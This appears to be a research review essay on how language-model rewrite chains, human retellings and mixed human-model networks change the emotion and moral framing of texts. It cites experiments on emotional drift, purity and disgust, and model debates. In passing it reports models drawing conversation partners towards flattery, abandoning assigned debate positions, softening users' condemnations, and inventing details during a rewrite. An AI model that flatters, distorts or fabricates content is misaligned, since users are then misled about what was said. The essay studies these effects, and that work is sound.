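The ecstatic post opened with "I'M SHAKING". In the version readers saw, "the user" is relocating to Seattle and feels a mix of excitement and anxiety. The emotion remains, but as information about a third person. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that a single rewrite can begin this kind of change in personal narratives, moving them from narrated action towards abstract reflection. Retrospective phrases such as "looking back" increased even when the instruction was to keep the writer's voice.

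Moral framing depends heavily on whether a text expresses anger or reports it. "They betrayed me" accuses the company, while "the user feels betrayed by a former employer" describes the user. A judge could reasonably label both as anger, so the 94% survival rate for anger may include many texts that no longer condemn anyone. The paper does not print the final versions of the angry posts, so we can't tell how many. The change of person could also affect any later moral scoring, because the models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested often changed their verdicts when a story moved into the third person.

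Readers rated the rewritten posts much less genuine than the originals, at 4.74 against 6.02 for the ecstatic post and 3.72 against 5.25 for the flat one. The rewrite of the flat post also invented a search for housing near a light rail line and turned the writer's last day at the old job into the starting date of the new one. Its low rating may be due more to these inventions than to lost emotion. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not show readers the angry or disgusted posts, so their surveys did not measure how people respond when a chain removes a condemnation.

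#### The last step

Anger and anxiety survived 100 relays between models, then dropped sharply in the single step that addressed a human reader. Anxiety fell from 96% to 27%, and 55% of the originally anxious posts were classified as hopeful. Anger fell from 94% to 59%, and 37% of the angry posts became hopeful. Joy was unaffected. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that mentioning a human reader activates the model's training to be helpful, which leads it to write more positively.

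That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the last instruction differed from the relay instruction in more than its audience. It also left out "the important parts" and asked for "one version". The researchers would need to change only "AI agent" to "human reader" to know that the audience made the difference. They could also have given the original posts directly to the final step. If anger fell just as far, the hundred relays would have had little to do with it, and an ordinary request to rewrite an angry message for someone else would carry the same risk.

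Rewriting can add emotional language. Abdulhai and colleagues found that when models revised the essays about self-driving cars, positive words increased by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, while the students' own revisions usually changed the amount of emotional language by less than 5%. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how often summarising a news interview once moved it between positive, neutral and negative. Between 7.3% and 8.6% of summaries went from neutral to negative, and only slightly more, at least 8.9%, went from negative to neutral. Because these shares are so close, one round of summarising would leave the overall balance almost unchanged.

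These studies used older models and different tasks, and counting emotional words measures something different from rating a whole text's intensity. A model revising an essay can also add adjectives, whereas the relay instruction encourages it to cut. The muting in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains is large, but it may be specific to relaying a summary.

### Purity and harm

The disgusted post uses the language of contamination and cleansing, which suggests a broader hypothesis that chains remove some kinds of moral concern more easily than others. Moral foundations theory, from psychology, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity), and liberty was added later. The disgusted post appeals to purity, and the angry one, which makes an accusation of betrayal, appeals largely to loyalty.

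A different kind of experiment gives the hypothesis some support. Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, gave nine models 3,302 moral dilemmas that each grew more serious over five steps. At every step, a model chose between two actions. Other models had matched each action to one of the six foundations. The researchers scored each foundation from −0.5 to 0.5, where 0 means that a model chose it half the time it was available.

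Care stayed between 0.13 and 0.24 for all nine models at every step. Purity changed the most. Most models became less favourable to it as the stakes rose, and some, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku (0.02 to −0.083), reversed their initial preference. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) also found that judgements about explicit physical harm held comparatively steady in most models after exposure to narratives that disturbed other moral judgements.

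How unstable purity looks depends on the measure. Wu and colleagues also ranked the nine models by how strongly they favoured each foundation and checked whether the ranking held from one step to the next. The average correlation was 0.85 for purity and only 0.42 for fairness, where 1 would mean that the order never changed. So the models' attitudes to purity shifted, but more or less together, while the ranking changed most for fairness.

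Purity was also rare in the dilemmas, accounting for 1,115 of the 33,020 actions (about 3%), compared with 38% for care. If these were spread evenly over the five steps, each purity score would be based on roughly 220 choices, and chance alone would typically move it by about 0.05 between two steps. Claude's shift of 0.10 is only about twice that. Most models moved in the same direction, which makes a real effect more likely, but they all faced the same dilemmas, so the wording of a few purity cases could have influenced every result.

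More importantly, these dilemmas differ from transmission chains because the model sees the whole history at each step and meets a new situation, so a change in its choice may be a sensible response to new facts. The experiment measures how much weight models give to purity when it conflicts with something else, which may have little to do with whether purity language survives a rewrite. On average, the nine models chose purity over loyalty 80% of the time. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, however, the post about betrayal kept its anger in 94% of runs, while the post about contamination kept its disgust in only 4%. Those chains used one post of each kind and a different model, so this is only weak evidence that we cannot predict which framings will last from the values a model favours in dilemmas.

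The loss also doesn't seem to come from models being unable to tell purity from other concerns. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 open models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* and found that each foundation, including purity, corresponds to a distinct direction in a model's internal activity. These directions form during pretraining, and later training alters only some of them. If Gemini is similar, it could recognise the disgusted post's moral content and still leave it out of a summary.

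No published study appears to score moral foundations at each step of a chain of model rewrites. The closest measurement, in *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025), covers one step. It used news articles in which people had marked the morally charged words, an average of about 24 per article. Three models summarised 60 of the articles in up to 200 words each. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3-70B kept about 5.9 distinct charged words per article. Asking it to preserve the article's moral framing raised this only to 6.5, but giving it the list of marked words raised it to 10.0.

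The summaries with more charged words also had a mix of moral categories closer to the original article's, so the gain was not confined to one type of concern. People who compared the summaries with the articles noticed less of a difference. They highlighted the passages they considered morally framed, then rated how well each summary preserved them on a five-point scale. Ordinary summaries scored 3.15 and those written from the list of marked words scored 3.33, a small but statistically significant improvement. The human evaluations also showed that a model told to keep moral language may add it when summarizing neutral parts of the article.

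## Whether models drift where people drift

Language models learned to write from human text, so chains of models might change stories in the same directions as chains of people. If they do, researchers can use cheap model chains to study how rumours spread, and automated rewriting will mostly repeat changes that people already make when they gossip. If they don't, models will change text in ways that human retelling would not. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, for instance, anger lasted and disgust almost vanished. We can only tell whether that is peculiar to models by looking at how people retell similar material.

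### Good deeds and bad ones

Two chain experiments directly tested how well people pass on moral content. The experimenters wrote pairs of short stories with the same outcome but a deliberate act in only one version. In one pair, Nigel finds his bike has a flat tyre, either because a thorn punctured it or because someone slashed it. In other pairs, the deliberate act was a good deed. Before the experiments, 133 people rated how morally good and how morally bad each version was.

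In the first experiment, 40 people formed ten chains of four. They read ten stories and typed them out from memory, knowing that the next person would read the result. Coders counted how many of the original statements survived. The deliberate versions survived no better than the accidental ones. But stories rated higher for goodness kept more of their statements (estimate 0.80, standard error 0.20), while badness ratings did not help predict survival.

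The second experiment put 36 people into twelve chains of three and measured the electrical activity of their skin, a sign of arousal, as they read. Goodness again predicted survival (0.38, standard error 0.11). More arousing stories seemed to survive less well, but the evidence is weak. The estimate was −0.70 (standard error 0.66) and shrank to −0.24 with a second coder's scores. This result also conflicts with a 2017 experiment by Stubbersfield and two colleagues, in which 120 people recalled urban legends in chains of three. People passed on highly emotional legends more accurately than mild ones, and it made no difference whether the emotion was positive or negative.

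The result about goodness is firmer but less simple than it sounds. The first experiment had only twenty texts, and the analysis had to separate the effect of goodness from those of emotion, length and several other features. In the same analysis, stories that mainly evoked anger or disgust survived better than those that evoked gratitude or elevation, the feeling of being moved by someone else's goodness. A story about a kind act that evokes gratitude is therefore more likely to survive because of its goodness but less likely to survive because of its emotion.

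The experimenters suggest that people pass on stories of good deeds to make a good impression on a stranger. They support this with a further test in which people recalled the same stories individually and remembered those about good deeds no better than the others.

Model chains often drift towards positive text, which seems to match the human finding, but Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains don't test that finding. It concerns how much of a good story lasts, and none of their posts described a good deed. Their chains instead added hope to posts that had almost none. A human chain that forgot the slashing would still leave Nigel with a flat tyre and wouldn't make the story hopeful. In the model chains, the judge's rating for hope rose from 0.02 to 1.51 out of 5 in the angry posts and from 0.23 to 1.52 in the anxious ones.

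The models did not make every text more cheerful either. The job announcements that varied in emotional strength all began as mildly positive, between 5.12 and 6.12 on a seven-point scale. After 100 steps, the ecstatic one had fallen to 3.93, about neutral, and the strong one had fallen from 5.89 to 3.01. The strong post had combined "thrilled" with "terrified", and Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the chain removed the positive context and left words that read as distress. A purely joyful post fell only slightly, from 7.00 to 6.81.

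### Disgust

People and models seem to differ on disgust. Heath, Bell and Sternberg proposed in 2001 that stories undergo "emotional selection", meaning people keep and repeat them partly for the emotions they stir. Their examples included the legend about earthworms in hamburgers. People were more willing to pass on a story the more disgusting it was.

Eriksson and Coultas, in *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats* (2014), pointed out that selection could act when people choose what to receive, when they memorise and recall it, and when they choose what to transmit. An ordinary chain tests only the second of these stages, so they tested all three with urban legends. As Stubbersfield recounts in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (2022), people picked the more disgusting legends from a list of headlines, preserved them better along a chain, and were more willing to share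 them.

Disgust may also help rules to survive. In *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols used a guide to manners for boys by the Renaissance scholar Erasmus to argue that sixteenth-century rules of etiquette lasted longer if they prohibited something disgusting. According to Morin, one group of coders used a checklist to mark which prohibited acts were disgusting, and another marked which rules still applied. Most of the rules against disgusting acts had survived, and most of the others had not.

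The coders were modern, which is a problem if, as the sociologist Norbert Elias argued, Europeans became more easily disgusted over the centuries. Modern coders would then find an act disgusting partly because a surviving rule had taught them to avoid it, and the same pattern would appear. The checklist reduces this risk but does not remove it. Morin adds that the effect would have been hard to detect a few years after publication, when Erasmus's fame was sustaining all the rules. A reviewer for *Metapsychology* found Nichols's account of how norms develop less successful than the rest of his book *Sentimental Rules*.

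Experiments also haven't always found a preference for disgusting stories. *Cross-cultural differences in emotional selection on transmission of information* (Eriksson, Coultas and de Barra, 2016) compared Americans with Indians. The Americans again favoured disgusting stories, but the Indians did not recall them better and preferred to share stories that evoked happiness or surprise. Acerbi's British participants did not preserve disgusting content better either. His disgusting story traced a hospital outbreak to contaminated faeces, while the neutral version said the disease spread by touch. He suggests that both may have held people's attention because both warned of infection. When he asked other people whether they would share the story anonymously online, they chose the disgusting version slightly less often.

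A preference for disgust therefore seems to depend on the culture and the material, and may not be a general human tendency that models lack. The two kinds of experiment also used disgust differently. The rats, maggots and faeces were facts in the stories, so a summary that drops the faeces loses the cause of the outbreak, whereas contamination was only a metaphor in Ghafouri and Ferrara's post. A fairer comparison would give a model both versions of Acerbi's hospital story and count the details that survive, as he did with people.

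### Five human experiments, repeated with ChatGPT

The best-known direct comparison of this kind is now mainly of historical interest, because it used the ChatGPT version available on 9 January 2023. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) took material from five experiments with people and had ChatGPT summarise it repeatedly. They preregistered the work, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance. For each experiment they ran five chains of three steps and measured how much of each kind of content survived.

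| Material | Content that people had favoured | Advantage of that content in ChatGPT's chains, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A couple's dinner party | Details that fit gender stereotypes | 6 |
| A girl's flight to Australia | Negative events over positive ones | 12 |
| A student's day | Social information over other details | 32 |
| A report on a product | Warnings of danger over other statements | 52 |
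| Two invented creation myths | Negative, social and biologically impossible details | 8 |

ChatGPT's preferences went in the human direction in all five. The flight story also contained ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, who could be helping her or stealing it. ChatGPT mostly interpreted these details negatively, as people had. This result is the most relevant to moral framing, because the chain created a wrongdoer where the original was ambiguous.

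"Human-like" here means that the models' preferences had the same direction as people's, not the same strength. Most of the experiments used a single story, so five chains can show that a result repeats for that story, but not that it holds for negative or social content in general. The largest effect also has an ordinary explanation. The product report was meant to help a friend who wanted to buy, for example, a running shoe, so a warning that the shoe can cause sprained ankles is the most useful thing in it, and any competent summariser would keep it.

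The prompt told ChatGPT to shorten the story and allowed it to omit information. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think this wording alone is unlikely to have produced the preferences, but they did not test other wordings. The text barely changed after the first step, so they conclude that a single summary is enough to reveal these preferences.

They also found differences between ChatGPT and people. People had remembered gossip and other social information equally well, whereas ChatGPT clearly favoured the gossip. People had at first been better at preserving details that broke gender stereotypes, and stereotypical details were better preserved only over the whole chain. ChatGPT favoured the stereotypical details from the first step.

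### The same mood with a different plot

Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, used a ChatGPT model of the same generation but found it less similar to people. They began with 116 stories that people had written to be happy, mildly happy, mildly sad or sad, without naming the emotions. In an earlier study, 348 other people had retold these stories in chains of three. Breithaupt and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same instructions, used separate accounts for the retellings, and recruited people to rate the results.

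On average, the stories stayed about as happy or sad whether people or ChatGPT retold them, but people and ChatGPT preserved the mood in different ways. At each retelling, 55% to 60% of the concepts in the human versions were new. ChatGPT cut the stories sharply at the first retelling and afterwards mostly replaced words with synonyms. It also shifted to words that people learn later in life, and used about half as many negations as people did (0.47% of words against 1.01%).

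One of their examples shows how a human chain can change the moral content of a story without changing its mood. The original describes a lonely, ailing neighbour whose wife "insists that she's needed elsewhere", which hints at criticism of her. By the second human retelling, she is doing her best to divide her time between her husband and a sick grandson. In the third, she looks after both of them and prefers the grandson's company because her husband fights with her about politics, an invented quarrel that excuses her. ChatGPT's third version still describes a lonely man looking out of his window while his wife cares for their grandchild. Ratings of happiness and sadness would probably not reflect the difference.

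This is a single chain that Breithaupt and colleagues chose as an illustration, and they did not score blame. Some of the difference may also come from people filling gaps in their memory, so a fairer test might let people reread the story as they write.

Both teams studied ChatGPT, but Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that it favored negative details, while Breithaupt and colleagues found that the mood stayed stable. Breithaupt and colleagues point out that Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted only the details kept from the original. A reteller could keep more of the bad events than the good ones and still preserve the overall mood by adding new content.

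The same distinction may explain why older and newer models appear to disagree about negativity. The ChatGPT of 2023 preserved bad news, whereas Gemini 3 Flash, the newer model that Ghafouri and Ferrara used, softened it. But their angry posts mostly stayed angry, and only the tone improved, from 1.28 to 2.24 on the seven-point scale of positivity. A count of surviving grievances might have found a preference for negative content there too. Nor is softening new. Perez and colleagues' models, which included GPT-3.5, drifted towards positive text when the instructions were open-ended. (Their review of earlier work lists positivity among the preferences that Acerbi and Stubbersfield found, but the preference was for negative content.)

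Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected most of these preferences to persist in later models, because developers would see little harm in them and so have no reason to train them away. An easy test of that prediction would be to run the flight story through a current model and score the retelling for its tone and which details survive.

### Where the similarities could come from

People's preferences may have evolved because ignoring a threat or a piece of gossip was harmful. Models have no such history, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that they acquire the preferences from their training text, because people have written and kept more text of the kinds they prefer. The result on stereotypes fits this account. Stubbersfield's review describes an experiment in which people favoured stereotypical details when they were communicating with someone, but not when they were only recalling. Much of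 a model's training text was written for readers, so a model could show the preference at once, without the steps that a human chain needs.

Human text is a worse explanation for the loss of disgust. If models simply reproduced the preferences in English-language writing, we might expect them to behave more like Eriksson and colleagues' American participants. Perez and colleagues also mention chains in which models, unlike people, were strongly biased towards factual information. Training that rewards accurate answers seems a likelier source of that bias than human text.

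There is little evidence that instruction tuning explains why models sometimes drift differently from people, though it is the obvious candidate. Acerbi and Stubbersfield contrast ChatGPT with GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback to reduce harmful output. But OpenAI also trained ChatGPT with human feedback, so a difference between the two would have to come from the amount or kind of tuning. In the two models that Perez and colleagues tested before and after tuning, tuning did not clearly change how positive the texts became. The most direct test would be to run the stories from the human experiments through the same model before and after tuning.

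### Choosing what to pass on

Another difference is that the design of a plain chain allows no selection between stories. People outside the laboratory can ignore a story, or read it and tell nobody, but a model told to rewrite a text has to produce something.

Acerbi also asked 1,200 people whether they would share the stories he had used in his chains. They said yes 27% of the time when sharing was anonymous and 18% when it was with friends. In both conditions, the odds of sharing were nearly twice as high for the negative story as for its neutral version. The threatening story had survived retelling better than its neutral version, but it had no clear advantage in sharing. These were stated intentions about only three stories, but they suggest that a preference people show when retelling a story can disappear when they decide whether to share it.

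Small differences in sharing compound quickly. Suppose that 32% of readers share a negative story and 20% share its neutral version, an odds ratio close to the one Acerbi measured, and that every share reaches the same number of new readers. The negative version then gains on the neutral one by a factor of 1.6 each round, and after five rounds it has about ten times as many readers. A plain chain would not reproduce this part of human drift, even if the model rewrote stories exactly as people do. An experimenter could add it by giving each model several stories and letting it pass on only one.

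Human choices also depend on the audience. In one experiment that Stubbersfield reviews, people preferred to pass positive stories to strangers and negative ones to friends. In another, negative stories had an advantage when the receiver was absent but not when the receiver was present. So there is no single human endpoint to compare a model with. The closest parallel in the model chains is the final step of Ghafouri and Ferrara's, where an instruction to write for a human reader made many anxious posts hopeful. People who soften a story for a stranger may be protecting the impression they make. A model has no reputation to protect, so the habit would have to come from its training, perhaps because human raters preferred reassuring answers. If the habit follows the human pattern, a model should soften a story less when told that its reader is an old friend than when told that its reader is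 a stranger.

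## Chains that mix models and people

Before a news story reaches readers, a reporter writes it, one company's model may condense it, another company's model may adapt it for a new audience, and an editor may rewrite the opening. Stories seldom pass through fifty copies of one model. If the people and models in a chain tend toward different moral framings, the final framing might fall halfway between theirs, or one participant might largely determine it. The outcome depends less on how often each participant acts than on how closely each one follows the text it receives.

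### Two models taking turns

The first worked example used a model that turns a condemning text neutral with probability 0.10 and a neutral text condemning with probability 0.02. Alone, it settles at 17% condemning texts. This example adds a second model that also turns condemning texts neutral with probability 0.10, but turns neutral texts condemning with probability 0.50. Alone, it settles at 0.50 / 0.60, or 83%. The second is called the heavy model because it changes texts more often, and the first is called the light model.

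Now let them alternate. If x is the share of condemning texts before the light model acts, then

share after the light model = 0.02 + 0.88x

share after the heavy model = 0.50 + 0.40 × (0.02 + 0.88x) = 0.508 + 0.352x

The cycle repeats when x = 0.508 / 0.648, or 78%. The light model then lowers the share to 71%, and the heavy model brings it back to 78%. Although the two models act equally often, the share stays well above 50%, the midpoint between their separate endpoints.

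At each step, the light model closes 12% of the distance to its own endpoint, and the heavy model closes 60%. If a coin toss decides which model acts next, the long-run share is the average of the two endpoints, weighted by those figures:

(0.12 × 17% + 0.60 × 83%) / 0.72 = 72%

The heavy model's endpoint has five times the weight of the light model's. Even if the heavy model handled only one step in ten, the share would settle at about 40%, more than double what the light model produces alone.

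Chains of a single model don't show this influence. In the earlier example, cutting both of the light model's probabilities to a tenth slowed the chain but left its endpoint at 17%. In the coin-toss chain, the same cut would reduce the light model's weight to a tenth and raise the long-run share from 72% to 82%. To predict a mixed chain, a researcher needs to know how often each model changes each kind of text, and has to assume that a model treats another model's writing as it treats its own, which may be false.

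### Learners with different priors

Griffiths and Kalish proved that a chain of sampling learners who share a prior settles into that prior. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, in *When extremists win* (2018), simulated chains of learners with different priors. Each learner read ten sentences in an artificial language, estimated how often a grammatical rule applied and wrote ten sentences for the next learner. Some learners expected the rule in 67% of sentences, but only weakly, as if they had seen just three sentences before. The others expected it in 9% of sentences, and more firmly, as if they had seen eleven.

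Chains of only weakly biased learners used the rule in 67% of sentences once they settled, and chains of only strongly biased learners used it in 9%, as the proof predicts. A chain with half of each settled at 27%, below the average prior of 38%. A weakly biased learner pools ten new sentences with three imaginary ones, so the text it reads makes up 77% of its evidence, compared with 48% for a strongly biased learner. In the mixed chain, the weakly biased learners' use of the rule fell from 67% to 36%, while the strongly biased learners' use rose only from 9% to 17.5%.

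A small minority of biased learners can have a large effect. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no preference and 5% strongly favoured the rule, as if they had already seen about a hundred sentences that followed it. The population ended up using the rule almost 80% of the time. The effect grows with the amount of text each learner passes on. The arithmetic of the previous example gives about 61% if each learner writes ten sentences and 78% if each writes a hundred. Navarro and colleagues also found, in a different simulation, that passing on more information strengthened the influence of the firmly biased learners. When learners picked the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, nearly everyone had adopted the rule by the hundredth step.

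Extreme learners don't always shift the average. In six further simulations, every learner had its own view and degree of confidence. The average moved noticeably in only one simulation, in which the most extreme learners were also the most confident and most of these learners were on the same side. In the others, the two sides roughly cancelled out, although the learners' views still became more alike.

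In another of their examples, jurors vote in turn on a notepad, and each can see the marks left by the previous vote. Some jurors start with a 60% prior for the plaintiff and trust the previous vote, while others start at 40% and ignore it. A jury of only trusting jurors settles at 67% for the plaintiff, because each counts the previous vote as new evidence even though everyone saw the same trial. In a jury with half of each kind, the figure falls to 43%, close to the 40% held by the jurors who ignore earlier votes. A model that treats an earlier model's summary as independent support for a claim could make the same mistake as the trusting jurors.

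Navarro and colleagues also tested the idea with people. Before Australia's 2016 election, they asked 320 Americans and Australians who would be prime minister afterwards. Each question came with advice from an imaginary friend who followed Australian politics but had been drinking. About 60% of the Americans took the friend's advice. Most Australians (58%) chose Malcolm Turnbull whatever the friend recommended. The researchers then built chains by linking each answer to a person who had received that answer as advice.

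In chains of Americans alone, the most common answer was Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister. Once 10% to 20% of the participants were Australian, it was Turnbull. In this case the Australians were both more stubborn and better informed, so their influence improved the answers. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, because a participant who ignores the text out of habit has the same influence as one who ignores it because they know the answer.

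Some real systems also differ from a chain because they read several texts at once. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, kept a single shared prior but let each learner hear from several people in the previous generation. Suppose there are two possible languages, and a speaker produces a sentence from the wrong one 5% of the time. If a learner hears two sentences from one language and one from the other, this evidence is 19 times more likely under the majority language, so the learner nearly always picks it.

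In Smith's simulation, learners' prior gave one language a probability of 60%, and each learner heard three sentences. With a single teacher per learner, 60% of the population ended up using that language. With several teachers and equal starting shares, 98% did. But with several teachers, the other language became dominant if the favoured one started with less than about 45% of the population. The starting mixture can therefore decide the outcome when learners combine sources, whereas its effect fades in a long chain with single teachers. A model that condenses three reports and must choose one framing might favour the majority in the same way.

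### Passing a text between models

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated 150 short news articles from English into another language and back a hundred times. In some chains, one small model did all the translating. In others, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, chosen at random, did each translation. Another model split each version into small claims and measured the share that the original article supported.

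This score fell by an average of 0.004 per round trip through French with Llama and 0.007 with Mistral. The mixed chain also lost about 0.007, and Mohamed and colleagues judged it slightly worse than either model alone. The losses through Thai were 0.018 for Llama, 0.038 for Mistral and 0.035 for the mixture. If both models had influenced the mixture equally, it would have lost about 0.028, so its loss was closer to that of Mistral, the less accurate translator. This is consistent with Llama being unable to restore what Mistral has lost. But the evidence is weak because the standard errors, around 0.02 for Mistral and the mixture, are about as large as the differences.

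The ranking was clearer for rephrasing. Llama kept the most of the original, followed by Mistral, then a mixture of the two, then a mixture that also included Gemma. One possible reason is that a model preserves its own kind of text well, so each change of model would give the next one unfamiliar wording to alter. But more models do not always mean more damage, since adding Gemma to the translation chains slightly slowed the early loss. By the hundredth iteration, the chains through several languages had all fallen to the same very low score.

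These scores measure factual loss rather than moral framing, but in one article the two changed together. The original reports that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell on a bend and wrecked a passing car. In Llama's chain through Thai, a bus had received the fine by the tenth iteration. By the fiftieth, the punishment had become compensation for the bus, which a rock had hit. By the hundredth, a small car was receiving the money, and nobody in the story was to blame.

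### When models talk to each other

Conversations between models provide more evidence about which models influence which. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate in pairs on 20 contested topics for 20 turns, one supporting a proposition and the other opposing it. They also had models debate copies of themselves. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers reflecting its content and style, then subtracted the average for its topic so that topic differences would not dominate the comparison.

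Debates between copies of the same model began in roughly the same region of this space, then separated, with each model ending in its own recognisable area. This also happened when the researchers removed the supporter and opposer roles. In the mixed debates, the two models usually finished closer together than when each debated itself, by 23.6% on average. To see which model had moved, Ko and Geiping measured the pull on each one, which is 0 if it stays at its own usual endpoint and 1 if it travels as far as its partner's.

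Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, at 0.67. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more when they debated Haiku than when they debated copies of themselves. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 instead drew their partners towards flattery.

These rankings are uncertain. GPT-4.1 nano is listed with only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so its high score may reflect that pairing rather than its influence in general. Haiku and Qwen influenced each other almost equally. Chance can also inflate the measured pull. If a model's debate with itself happens to end unusually far from its partner's region, another run will probably end nearer, which would count as pull even if the partner had no effect. Most models also moved sideways from the line between the two endpoints by roughly 0.8 of its length, so the partner's usual position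 explains only part of where they finished.

#### What happened to their stances

After each turn, Ko and Geiping asked each model how far it agreed with the proposition, on a scale from 1 to 5. When models debated copies of themselves without assigned sides, each model's score settled at its own level. Grok 4.1 leaned towards support, while Haiku stayed below the midpoint. Neither drifted towards an extreme. Because the scores combine 20 different propositions, a high average may reflect a general tendency to agree rather than a moral outlook.

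When different models debated with assigned sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutrality whichever side they argued, while Grok remained strongly supportive throughout. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposition came to support it, which adds to the evidence that models may not keep an assigned persona.

Grok's messages became more like its opponent's in style even when their positions stayed far apart, and Haiku, whose style changed least, did not have the firmest stance. So if one model dominates another in tone, that doesn't mean its moral position will also prevail.

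#### Models talking to copies of themselves

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes the best-known pattern in conversations between copies of a model. More than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophical discussion to mutual gratitude and then to very short symbolic messages, according to Ko and Geiping's summary. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. The models had received only a minimal instruction to interact, according to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025). One proposed explanation is that each copy responds with slightly more warmth than it received, so a small bias grows with every turn.

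Later models vary in whether they show the bliss pattern. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted conversations between copies of a model into six phases, the last two of which correspond to the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there, while other conversations never reached them. The pattern therefore isn't limited to Anthropic's models, but it isn't universal either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, also assigned the phases, which may have affected where the boundaries between them fell.

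#### Why conversation is not transmission

Unlike a model in a rewriting chain, a model in a conversation can reread its earlier messages to keep to a position. It can also agree, object or change the subject without restating the other side's view. The bliss conversations had no original message to preserve, so they show what models produce when they have little else to respond to.

Ko and Geiping's results are therefore a poor guide to which model's stance would prevail in a rewriting chain. Grok might keep its stance through 20 turns of debate because it can still read its opening argument, but lose it after two rewrites by another model. An experiment could compare debates and chains directly by using the same models and topics but giving each new participant only the latest message.

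### People in the chain

A person's effect on a chain depends on when that person acts and what they are allowed to change. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, divided short-story writing into planning, drafting and two rounds of review and revision, and gave each stage to a different participant, either a person or GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They collected 427 stories with 333 human contributors. They measured diversity by comparing stories that different chains wrote from the same prompt, with higher scores for stories that were less alike.

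Stories written entirely by people averaged 0.53 for diversity, and those written entirely by the model averaged 0.19. When a person took one role in an otherwise automated chain, the final stories scored between the two. Diversity was 0.40 when the person did the revising, 0.36 when the person planned the story, and 0.28 when the person wrote the first draft. Having a person only review the model's drafts made almost no difference, with a score of 0.21.

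Human revisers have the advantage that no model rewrites the text afterwards. They also acted twice, once in each round, while planners and drafters acted only once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of acting last from the effect of acting more often. Comparing planners with drafters is fairer. Chains with human planners and chains with human drafters had similar diversity at the first draft, but the model's later rounds reduced it more in the chains with human drafters.

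The difference may come from how the model edits. Another model classified the edits in the chains that had only people or only GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo mostly paraphrased and elaborated, while people more often dropped parts of the plot or changed their meaning. A plan fixes the events, which paraphrasing tends to preserve. This fits Ghafouri and Ferrara's two angry and disgusted posts, where condemnation lasted when it was built into the plot but faded when it was expressed in adjectives. The texts in these chains were fictional stories, though, and nobody scored their moral content. The judges also rated the human revisers' stories as somewhat less creative on average than those in the other mixed chains.

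#### A network of people and Grok

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, studied a network rather than a chain. They arranged 25 positions in a five-by-five grid and gave each one a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant in each position read three to five statements, including those of its neighbours, picked the one the group would most likely agree with, and revised it to reflect the group's views. One network consisted of 200 people, and another combined 100 people with 100 responses from xAI's Grok-4-Fast. The researchers also ran 42 Grok-only networks, 21 with these instructions and 21 with different ones.

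They coded each final statement as −1, 0 or 1 and measured polarisation as the variance of these scores. A network split evenly between the two sides scores 1, and one in full agreement scores 0. They also measured the correlation between each position and its neighbours, with 1 being a perfect correlation.

| Network | Runs | Final polarisation | Correlation with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
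| Grok only | 21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Half people, half Grok | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The mixed network ended with less polarisation than either of the others. The confidence interval for the Grok-only networks implies that single runs differed with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a gap of 0.25 between two networks that each ran once could easily be chance. Gaubert and colleagues call their results preliminary. If the result held up, it would be a striking case of a mixture that behaves unlike either of its parts.

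Polarisation can also be low because one side has disappeared, without any compromise. In the mixed network, statements rejecting the link between red meat and disease disappeared, leaving supportive and neutral ones. A network that has lost one side scores as less polarised than one that keeps both, even if the lost side included a large minority at the start. The majority effect in Smith's model could cause this loss, since participants read several statements and kept one.

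The instructions Grok received affected polarisation about as much as who took part. When Grok was told to give its own opinion rather than reflect the group's, final polarisation rose significantly, from 0.36 to 0.57. People and Grok also received somewhat different instructions, because Grok's prompt included an explanation of the experiment and repeated the group's opinions when it revised. The topic, red meat, is a health question chosen partly to avoid strong political loyalties. On a moral question, people might follow the group less readily, which would make them more like the stubborn learners in Navarro's simulations.

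### When a model edits what people say to each other

On a social network, a model may shape what people say to each other without posting anything itself, for instance by polishing their posts before they go out. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much such polishing changes the opinion expressed. They gave nine models social media posts and arguments on 13 contested topics to polish and told them to preserve the original meaning. Classifiers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

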